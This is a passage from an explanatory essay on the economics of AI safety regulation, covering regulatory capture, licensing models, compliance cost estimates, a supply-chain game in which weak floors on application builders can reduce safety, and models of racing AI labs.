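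The formula applies to costs that grow with output. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, describes these as the traditional focus of this theory. A fixed cost, such as a yearly audit, doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve, so it raises prices only if it drives some small firms out or keeps new ones from starting.

Salop and Scheffman also find that a whole industry can profit from a rule that raises every firm's costs equally, if entry is difficult and customers keep buying at higher prices. Buyers usually lose, but they can gain if the rule makes the product worth more to them. The paper's measure of welfare, like Valletti's, leaves out harm to third parties.

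### Regulatory capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit, an idea now known as regulatory capture. He argued that an industry with political power would rather have barriers to entry than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

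In his main statistical test, Stigler examined state limits on the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s. They were looser where farmers had more trucks, where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances (trucks competed better on short ones), and where roads were good. Together these three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But a state that simply wanted to protect its highways would also set looser limits where roads were good, so the test doesn't show that private interests explain everything.

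The railroads were trying to hold back a different industry, and other industries could try to do the same to AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies could lobby a central AI regulator to hinder products that compete with them. Ball, who prefers voluntary certification in exchange for protection from some lawsuits, also thinks regulators would find it hard not to defer to AI companies that know far more than they do. But Ball notes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

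Politics can also favor small firms. Stigler notes that the American oil import quotas of 1959 allowed the smallest refineries to import an amount equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest 3.8 percent. The revenue thresholds in the state AI laws are a similar concession to small firms.

Later economists have softened the theory. One critic, writing in ProMarket fifty years later, objected that Stigler "overclaims". Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's work, accepts that a rule can improve safety and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). His examples are drug approval, whose costs large companies handle better than small innovators, and the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law, which led many small banks to close.

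### When an industry sets its own standard

Leland concludes that an industry would tend to set its own standard too high, because sellers gain from the higher price that a strict standard brings and ignore what buyers lose. In the invented market used above to illustrate his model, the best floor was 0.36, but sellers maximizing their total gain would set it at about 0.47. The price would rise from 1.00 to 1.13, the sellers' gain would rise by 4 percent, and the buyers' gain would fall by 31 percent.

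*Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (Gehrig and Jost, 1995) gives a more favorable account, in which sellers may benefit from setting and enforcing quality standards themselves. They have more reason to do so when they are few and can easily monitor each other. Frontier developers are few, but they can't easily inspect each other's training runs.

Leading firms can also want a floor that is too low, as in the model by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell. They benefit from a high floor if they already meet it and others can't, but prefer a low one if a higher one would force them to change. The record on AI so far looks more like the second case. New York dropped its audit requirement after heavy influence from industry, and its amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely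 with California Law*. In California, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the bill included yearly independent audits and penalties of up to 10 percent of computing costs for a first violation. Companies that wanted expensive rules to keep out competitors would have had good reason to support both audit requirements.

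### A model in which licensing reduces the supply of skill

In Leland's model, a floor raises the price, which brings better sellers back. Berk and van Binsbergen (2019), in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, model a market with no better sellers to bring back, because the number of skilled people is fixed and all of them already want to sell. Unskilled people can pose as skilled, and Berk and van Binsbergen call those who do charlatans. Buyers can see each seller's score on a test that is sometimes wrong. They know how likely a seller with a given score is to be skilled and pay accordingly, so on average they get what they pay for.

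Suppose there are 10 skilled people and 100 unskilled people, and each unskilled person wants to hire one seller. Skilled people average 1 on the test and unskilled people average 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Unskilled people can pose as skilled at no cost, so there are 110 possible sellers for 100 buyers. With no rule, the 10 lowest scorers find no customers. A licensing rule then requires a score of at least 0.5.

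| | Skilled sellers at work | Charlatans at work | Chance that a seller is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 9.9 | 90.1 | 10% |
| Minimum score of 0.5 | 6.9 | 30.9 | 18% |
| Perfect disclosure of who is skilled | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The minimum score nearly doubles a buyer's chance of finding a skilled seller. But it also excludes three skilled people whom nobody can replace, so fewer buyers get a real service. In this model, a standard therefore lowers the combined welfare of buyers and sellers, while disclosure raises it by helping skilled people prove themselves.

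Buyers as a group lose under both policies when skill is scarce enough, because they have fewer sellers to choose from and prices rise. If all 100 buyers in the example value a real service equally, then under perfect disclosure they bid against each other for 10 sellers until the price equals that value, and they gain nothing. The skilled sellers collect the benefit, and Berk and van Binsbergen offer this as the reason trade groups lobby for high standards.

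The result assumes that the supply of skill is fixed, that buyers judge the odds correctly, and that the test sometimes fails good sellers. It also depends on who is harmed. The paper finds that a standard doesn't help buyers even when charlatans injure them, because buyers already avoid low scorers or pay them less. Third parties can't protect themselves this way. In the example, the minimum score removes 59 charlatans but loses three real services. If each charlatan did third parties harm worth more than about a twentieth of a real service, the rule would be worth having.

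The model partly fits AI because the number of people who know how to build a frontier system safely is nearly fixed in the short run. But if a license test wrongly stopped one laboratory, its researchers could join another, and much of their skill would stay in use. For AI, the model is more useful as a warning about inaccurate tests than as a general argument against floors.

### The public dispute over AI licensing

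Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". That same month, Microsoft proposed licenses for the most capable models. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which requires no license. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint included mandatory evaluation of advanced models.

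Critics saw a commercial motive. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". That month Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said hurt start-ups.

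Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. This is a good answer as far as the heavier duties go. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that start-ups that only build on other companies' models are not frontier developers under New York's law either. A threshold based only on computing power offers less lasting protection because, as Ball points out, a fixed threshold will cover more models as the technology advances, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

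### What compliance would cost

Defenders of floors also argue that compliance is cheap compared with training a frontier model. The most detailed estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a group that wanted stricter rules. It covers the European Parliament's draft requirements for general-purpose models, which were heavier than the other versions then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the estimated cost is about €0.8 million, or 1.34 percent of a €61 million investment. This includes five extra staff for three months, about €100,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the estimate is €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of a €2 billion investment.

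Investment grew 33-fold between the two models, while the cost of compliance less than doubled. Critics worry about this pattern, but even the smaller developer could easily pay these amounts. The percentages are somewhat low because The Future Society counted the full price of buying chips, which a developer can reuse or rent. If hardware cost a tenth as much, the shares would be about 1.9 and 0.6 percent.

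American estimates are also small. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), a post for the American Enterprise Institute, discusses a reporting rule that the Commerce Department had proposed for frontier developers. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours of work a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. The US Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups said this was much too low. Rinehart asked three language models to estimate the first-year work and got 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He took these and similar exercises as a sign that officials underestimate costs, though for this rule only one of the three answers was far above the official 333.

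Rinehart later applied a similar method to New York's RAISE Act for AEI, before the final amendments, and estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. Even at $400 an hour, the upper estimate comes to $1.1 million, about 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. These estimates come from language models and are weak evidence, but the true cost would have to be about 18 times the upper estimate to reach the $20 million in the opening illustration.

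These figures cover staff time and testing, but licensing would add the cost of waiting. The Future Society estimated the investment behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at €457 million and the cost of compliance at about €1 million. If financing that investment cost 10 percent a year, a three-month wait for approval would add another €11 million, not counting customers lost to a rival. The delay would hurt a young company with one product more than a company with ten.

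Some requirements would be hard for open-weight developers to meet however much they spent. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for dangerous requests, but a company that lets people download its model often can't, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Ball mentions both difficulties and still judges that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks in 2025. A duty to monitor users might exclude open developers completely, even if it cost closed developers almost nothing. The critics' case is therefore much stronger against such rules than against the reports and frameworks that the states now require.

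### Fewer firms, and more or less safety

If a floor does reduce the number of developers, the effect on safety depends partly on where the danger comes from. Suppose each of five developers has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 4.9 percent. With three such developers, it would be 3.0 percent. But if the danger comes mainly from use of the systems, and the three remaining developers take over all the customers of the two that left, each one's risk rises to about 1.7 percent and the chance of at least one disaster is again about 4.9 percent.

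Developers that survive the floor with secure profits have more to lose from a scandal and more money for testing, and they may feel less pressure to release a model early. But with fewer developers in the market, customers have fewer alternatives if one becomes careless, and a flaw in a popular model can affect far more people at once. The regulator also has fewer independent experts to consult, which makes regulatory capture easier.

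A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of these effects. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly has reason to back a testing requirement whether it wants to prevent disasters or to burden its rivals. Support also doesn't depend only on a company's size. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, a much smaller French developer known for open-weight models, all said they would follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Opponents have interests too. Meta was giving away open-weight models when LeCun accused its competitors of seeking capture.

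One useful question is whether a requirement would exclude a developer whose model is no more dangerous than those of the developers who support it. A duty to monitor every user would exclude an open-weight developer even if its model were too weak to do serious harm, whereas a duty that applied only to models shown by testing to have dangerous capabilities would not exclude that developer.

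## Models of the AI supply chain: whom the floor should bind

In the models so far, one firm makes each product, but many AI products have two makers. A base-model developer trains a general-purpose model, and an application builder adapts it for a particular use, such as summarizing doctors' notes. A legislature can impose a safety floor on either firm or both, and a floor on one can change how much safety work the other does.

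*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, July 20, 2026) analyzes this choice with a game between the two firms. Its main finding is that a weak floor on the builder alone can make the final product less safe than it would be with no floor. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on suppliers. The suppliers may then relax their own checks because they know the restaurants have to catch any problem.

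### The game

The simplest version, in which the firms choose only how safe to make the product, comes from the first draft of the paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025). The regulator first announces the floors. The developer then brings the model to some level of safety, *x*. The builder sees *x* and raises safety to a final level, *y*. The product earns revenue of *r* for each unit of final safety. The developer keeps a share *δ* of the revenue and the builder keeps the rest, so their payoffs are

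developer: *δry* − *c*₀*x*²

builder: (1 − *δ*)*ry* − *c*₁(*y* − *x*)².

The squares mean that each improvement costs more than the last. If either firm quits, both get nothing.

Let *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1, and let the firms split the revenue evenly. With no floor, the builder adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. It reaches that point at 0.25, whatever the developer did. The developer makes the same calculation and also contributes 0.25, so final safety is 0.50. Each firm's payoff is 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

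Now suppose the law requires the builder to reach 0.49, which the product already does. If the developer does nothing, the builder must supply the whole 0.49 itself. That costs it 0.49² = 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, leaving a profit of about 0.005, which is still better than quitting. The developer spends nothing and its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, so it stops investing in safety.

| Floor on developer | Floor on builder | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Builder's payoff |
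|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| none | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| none | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The developer earns half the floor if it invests nothing and 0.1875 if it carries on as before, so it stops investing once the floor passes 0.375. Floors below 0.375 change nothing. Between 0.375 and 0.50, final safety equals the floor and is lower than it would be without one. The loss is largest just above 0.375, where the product loses a quarter of its safety.

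### When a floor on the builder backfires

A floor at or above the unregulated safety level, here 0.50, can't reduce safety, because any product that reaches the market has to meet it. The firms may instead give up, in which case there is no product.

Laufer and colleagues prove, though, that some floor just below the unregulated level backfires in every version of the game with these cost formulas, as long as safety earns some revenue and each firm gets part of it. With a floor of 0.499, for example, the developer loses 0.0005 in revenue by cutting its investment to zero but saves 0.0625 in costs. As the floor approaches 0.50, the loss shrinks to nothing and the saving stays the same. In some versions of the game, the builder would quit if it had to do all the work, so the developer does just enough to prevent that, which is still less than it did without the floor.

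The worst floor reduces final safety more when the developer was supplying most of the safety beforehand. The reduction is about 39 percent if the developer keeps 80 percent of the revenue, or if safety costs the builder four times as much as it costs the developer. It is 10 percent if the developer keeps only 20 percent of the revenue.

Firms might also renegotiate the split once they know the floor, as they do in the first draft's example. They choose the split with the highest combined payoff, which gives the developer about 88 percent. The developer then contributes 0.245 instead of nothing, but final safety is still 0.49. Renegotiation narrows the range of floors that backfire from 0.375–0.50 to roughly 0.44–0.50, because at lower floors the firms do better with a split that removes the developer's reason to cut back.

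A strict floor on the builder alone raises safety, but at the builder's expense. With a floor of 1.0, the developer contributes 0.29, just enough to keep the builder in business, and takes all the profit. If the developer could choose the builder's floor, it would set it at about 1.125, which would more than double the developer's payoff. So a developer may have a commercial reason to support strict rules for the companies that build on its models.

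### How floors on both firms can help both

Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the builder double final safety and raise each firm's payoff from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms could invest that much without a law, but each pays the full cost of its own safety work and receives only half of the revenue from it, so both invest too little.

A promise between the two firms wouldn't solve this. Suppose both agree to contribute 0.5 each, and the developer does so. The builder can now add only 0.25 and earn 0.313 instead of the 0.25 it would get by keeping its word. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than if it had never agreed. It can foresee this, so it doesn't invest the extra amount. The two floors make the promise enforceable, and Laufer and colleagues therefore call regulation a commitment device. They prove that a small increase above the unregulated levels always helps both firms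 in this game, if the final level rises twice as much as the developer's.

This gives firms an honest commercial reason to ask for regulation, which complicates the dispute about regulatory capture. A developer that supports floors on itself and its customers may only want to be sure that its partners do their share, rather than to prevent a catastrophe or exclude rivals.

A floor on the developer alone can't backfire here, since the builder adds 0.25 in any case. But the developer bears the cost, and with these numbers it would quit if its floor went above about 0.68. A much lower floor, set at the 0.25 the developer already contributes, would keep it from cutting back, and then no floor on the builder could lower safety.

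### Adding performance

In June 2025 Laufer and colleagues replaced this game with one in which both firms also choose how well the product performs, and the journal version keeps that change. The floors still apply only to safety. If the split is even and the costs of safety and performance don't affect each other, floors on the builder backfire over the same range, 0.375 to 0.50. But the builder loses less because it also profits from performance. With a floor of 0.49, its payoff is about 0.19, compared with 0.005 in the simpler game.

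Laufer and colleagues solved this game for 105,651 pairs of floors. Some weak floors on the builder backfired, some pairs of floors made both firms better off, and some very strict pairs made the firms quit. In a second set of 49,686 games, the firms could choose the revenue split after learning the floors. They chose it to maximize their total payoff, the product of their payoffs, or the payoff of the worse-off firm. Floors backfired under each rule, but only in a narrow range and with modest losses of safety. A wider range of floors benefited both firms, and the total payoff was highest with floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the builder.

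The general theorem carries over if safety work doesn't raise the cost of performance too much. With the other parameters at 1, a firm that adds *a* to performance and *s* to safety pays *a*² + *s*² + 2*kas*. Some floor on the builder backfires whenever *k* is below 1 for both firms. This condition holds when safety and performance help each other, when they are unrelated, and in many cases when they conflict.

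These results concern hypothetical firms, and the paper presents no measurements. Laufer and colleagues say their findings show what can happen rather than what current laws do. A range of floors "just below what firms already do" is also quite narrow, so a legislature would probably not choose one by accident, though lawmakers who copy existing industry practice into law could come close.

### Competition and contracts

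The game has only one developer, and competition would weaken the result considerably. Under a floor of 0.49, a builder whose developer contributed nothing earns 0.005. If a rival developer still contributed 0.25, the builder could earn 0.1875 by switching. Laufer and colleagues accept that competition between developers could reduce backfiring. There are about five frontier developers, so many builders could switch, but they would have to know which base model is safer. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that a medical software company can't easily identify weaknesses it inherits from the base model. If builders can't tell which model is safer, a developer won't gain customers by being more careful.

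The developer in the game also receives its share however little it contributes. A contract requiring a certain level of safety from the developer would solve the problem without a second floor. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) comes closer to modeling such a contract. In it, one developer negotiates a separate access fee with each of several competing builders. Only the builders bear safety-related costs, yet the developer may still invest in safety, and builders are willing to pay it for extra safety training. A legal duty on builders could therefore lead them to buy more safety from the developer. A large bank could probably negotiate such terms, but a three-person start-up would usually have to accept the developer's standard terms.

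In practice, the two firms' work also overlaps more than in the game. As *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) points out, the developer often supplies the computing infrastructure on which the builder adapts the model. The developer can therefore still add safeguards, or charge for them, after the first release.

### What kind of safety, and for whom

A floor can backfire only if the firms would invest in safety without a law. In the game they do, because safety earns revenue, but sometimes it doesn't. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, notes that Ford sold seat belts for an extra $9 in its 1956 safety campaign and gained no competitive edge. If customers pay nothing for a kind of safety and the firms have no other reason to provide it, the firms have no voluntary investment to cut, and a floor on the builder can only help.

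The warning is therefore stronger for harms that customers notice, such as errors in medical summaries, than for catastrophes. A developer that guards against catastrophes mainly because it fears lawsuits might do less if the law made builders responsible. A developer acting on its founders' beliefs probably wouldn't cut back, especially since a maker of medical software can hardly take over the job of stopping a model from helping to design a pathogen.

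That last point reflects another simplification in the game, which measures safety with a single number and so lets the builder make up for anything the developer leaves out. If a real builder can't do that, the loss from a weak floor could be larger than in the game, because the builder might pass its own test while the base model's flaws remain. The game also assumes that the builder never makes the model less safe, but Laufer and colleagues note that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, particularly when its weights are open. This is a good reason to have some floor on builders, even if the developer has one too.

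Neither firm's payoff includes harm to outsiders, so "both better off" refers only to the firms. The game also leaves out the extra users that a better product can attract, which Ronnen's model includes.

### Builders that the floor misses

Imperfect enforcement and partial coverage can make a floor more likely to backfire. Suppose the developer sells one base model to many builders, with the same costs and even split as before, and the floor covers only half of them. Every product has a safety of 0.50 without a floor. A floor of 0.55 leads the developer to halve its contribution, from 0.25 to 0.125, because extra work on the base model no longer earns it anything from covered products. Covered products reach 0.55, but the others fall to 0.375, so average safety drops from 0.50 to about 0.46.

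This floor is above the unregulated level, so the guarantee against backfiring holds only for the products that the floor reaches. In this example, average safety improves only if the floor exceeds 0.625. The same arithmetic applies if the law covers every builder but half of them ignore it without penalty. The increased risk comes from a weaker base model underneath products that people were already using, not from customers moving to uncovered products.

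When a strict floor makes firms in the game quit, the product disappears along with its risk, but real customers might turn to a developer or builder the law doesn't cover.

### Which existing rules look like the case that backfires

The closest candidates are laws about particular uses of AI. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation focus on uses and their effects rather than on technical features. This is reasonable because a tool for screening job applicants and a spelling checker pose very different risks. The paper also recommends looking at the whole chain that leads to a harm, and the backfiring model gives a reason why regulation focused on uses should do so.

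Rules for automated decisions take effect in Colorado and California on January 1, 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). Colorado's law, SB 26-189, replaced a broader 2024 act that never took effect. *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology toward its results. Enforcement may be light at first. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the state's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but objects that this promise doesn't bind the state. The safety concern is that a developer might expect its careful customers to take precautions on its behalf while its careless customers do nothing.

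Neither state's rules set a measurable level of safety, so nobody can yet say whether they require less than companies already do. How well the rules fit the supply-chain model also depends on the duties that these and other laws place on the firms that train the underlying AI models.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois bind base-model developers, so they don't resemble the case that backfires. The EU AI Act comes closest to the arrangement that helps both firms in the game, because it has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models and for companies that build applications. But both firms benefit only if the developer's duties require safety work that application companies can rely on. If the developer only has to publish a framework, and that framework makes modest promises, the developer would be almost as free to cut back on safety as it would be with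 no floor.

Laufer and colleagues also compare AI with older industries. Reporters and other investigators documented fatal crashes involving Amazon's delivery contractors, which were under pressure from Amazon's financial and management policies. Amazon denied liability and argued that the contractors were responsible. Some labor regulators favor "joint employment", which makes both companies responsible for protecting workers. The case shows how a powerful company can benefit when legal duties fall on its smaller partners, but it doesn't show that a weak floor made deliveries more dangerous than no floor would have.

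## Models of the AI race: floors when firms compete on speed

The firms in the earlier models compete on price and quality. AI developers also compete to be first, because the first company with a much better system may win most of the customers or build a lead that rivals can't close. Safety work uses time and computing power, so each developer has a reason to skimp on it, and more reason if it expects its rivals to skimp.

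### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reduces this argument to a one-round game. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

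Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by 1/µ times the cut, and beating a rival to success is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the one race in *n* that the team would have won anyway. Balancing the two gives

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or full safety if this is more than 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

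If a law now requires all five teams to reach 0.8, each would still like to undercut the others, so they all stay exactly at the floor. Every score falls by the same amount, so each team still wins one race in five, but the chance of disaster drops to 20 percent. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.04 to 0.16, a gain no team could have achieved by being careful alone.

If the law doesn't cover one of the five teams, that team does best with a safety level of about 0.5. It then wins half of all races, and the chance of disaster is about 35 percent. The partial floor is still much better than none, but it shifts wins to the least careful team even though no work moves abroad.

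*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that most race models assume the winner takes everything, which may not be true of AI. A newer model relaxes that assumption and quantifies the race.

### Three racing laboratories

In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this interval the takeoff period. Each lab chooses its research share, while its safety share stays at 5 percent.

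The danger has two sources. Having a model of a given capability in use creates *state hazard*, which builds up every month. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, creates *step hazard*, which builds up with each gain in capability. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces both:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × *e*^(−*S*),

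where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower lab reaches each level knowing more about safety but spends longer there. In Gan's main case the extra knowledge matters more, so delay lowers risk.

In this model of three labs, a catastrophe at any one destroys the future profits of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. If one lab finishes a year ahead of the other two, which are tied, it has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three finish together.

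Finishing a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent because the money comes sooner, and by another 2.5 percent because the lab is more likely to win the prize. But when one lab delays alone, it removes only a third as much hazard as all three labs would by delaying together. A lab will therefore wait another month only if a month's wait by all three would cut cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. (A cumulative hazard of *H* means a catastrophe probability of 1 − *e*^(−*H*).) If the labs chose one research share together, one of them would win the prize whatever their speed, and they would wait another month if it cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 points.

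| | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule on research | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |

With a research share of 0.06 percent, the labs still finish in 69 months because their computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually becomes a lot of research. A legislature would be more likely to accept something like the 12-month limit, which lowers risk much less.

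### A floor on safety effort compared with a limit on speed

Gan also raises every lab's safety share, which amounts to an input floor.

| Required safety share | Research share when racing | Catastrophe probability when racing | Catastrophe probability under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The floor lowers risk but doesn't change the reward for arriving early. With more safety knowledge, each further month of delay also removes less hazard. Labs therefore have less reason to wait, so they speed up. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on audits that doesn't limit each company's speed.

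The labs' reaction cancels only about a quarter of the benefit. By Gan's formulas, a 25 percent safety share would cut risk to about 46 percent if research stayed at half of computing power, but racing raises it to 53.6 percent. Even that may be too pessimistic, because labs that use 25 percent of their computing power for safety and 75 percent for research have none left for customers. They accept this only because the model leaves out revenue from customers during the race.

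The 4.1 percent figure combines the higher safety share with a common rule on research. The rule accounts for nearly all of the reduction, since it lowers risk to 5.8 percent with no extra safety effort. A more modest speed limit, allowing at most 12 months of delay, leaves risk at 47 percent, not far below the level under the 25 percent safety floor. A speed limit also needs strict enforcement, since a lab that secretly breaks it gains an advantage over all the others. Of the bills before Congress, only the SAFE AI Act draft, which limits capability gains, comes close to such a rule.

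A floor on results can slow a race even when a floor on effort doesn't. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, models two firms choosing when to release a product that becomes better and safer with development time. Suppose the first to release gets 60 percent of the market, and firms discount the future at half the rate at which quality improves. By Qi's formulas, a firm with no rival would release at 67 percent of the maximum quality, but two competing firms would release at about 31 percent. A law requiring 67 percent would make both wait, because in the model they can only reach the standard by taking longer. A real developer might instead meet a testing requirement by hiring more testers and keep its release date.

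Qi also argues that a mandatory waiting period between announcing a model and releasing it would backfire, because firms would freeze their models earlier to keep their place in line. This doesn't seem to follow from the paper's own assumptions, because a wait that postpones both firms' income equally gives neither a new reason to hurry.

### When only one lab slows down

Gan compares a limit on one lab's research with the same limit on all three.

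| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one lab restrained | Catastrophe probability, all restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, restraining one lab achieves less than a third of what the common rule does. The rivals also slow down, but this contributes little. In the first row, risk would have been about 61 percent instead of 57 if they had stayed at 50 percent.

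When a safety floor slows some labs, uncovered rivals may slow down too or speed up. In Gan's model, a small step back by one lab leads the others to slow down if the prize is large compared with the value of each lab's existing business, and to speed up if it is small. The model's main case lies exactly on the boundary between the two. UChicago Harris (2026) summarizes a different, more hopeful model by three economists, in which rivals should slow down too if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed. The net effect of a law that binds only some labs therefore depends on how the others react, and economists can't yet predict whether they would slow down or speed up.

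### How much depends on the scenario

Gan warns that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of risk at any lab. The 75 percent probability, the 18 months and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes, rather than predicts, that labs will put half of their computing power into research, and then chooses the strength of the contest so that racing labs do so.

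In a second calibration, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. A common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, with a research share of 0.72 percent. Compared with the main case, the gap between racing and the common rule falls from 69 percentage points to 21, and the extra safety a racing lab requires to accept a month's delay falls from 33 times what the labs would require if they acted together to 6.9 times.

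The contest for the prize also matters less in the lower-risk case. In the main case, making the prize independent of speed closes 91 percent of the gap if it is the first change, but only 39 percent if the labs already count all the hazard they create. The average of these two figures is 65 percent, compared with an average of 44 percent in the lower-risk case.

Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10 percent. When the risk is below about 11.8 percent, labs in the model don't choose the assumed research share, however strong or weak the competition is. They would go faster even without a prize for speed, because each ignores most of the danger it creates. Someone who thinks the risk is that low can accept the general argument about incentives but can't rely on the figures in the tables.

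"Coordination" here means only that the labs follow a common rule that maximizes their joint profits. The rule leaves out the benefits to consumers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

### When firms slow down without a law

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves. Each firm can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between those limits. The leading model poses no danger while current safety methods can handle it. Beyond that point, a disaster that ends both firms' profits occurs at rate λ. Each unit of capability a firm adds raises its own profit by α and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount, β.

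Racing instead of keeping pace with safety adds 1 − *g* units of capability per period. When λ is constant, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because racing pays better even when both do it.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing forever is not.

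With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, both firms would prefer the slower pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. A law with fairly light penalties could help in this range, since each firm wants to go slowly as long as the other does. Below 0.5, the firms don't want to be restrained, because a disaster costs them only their profits, so a law would have to force them to slow down.

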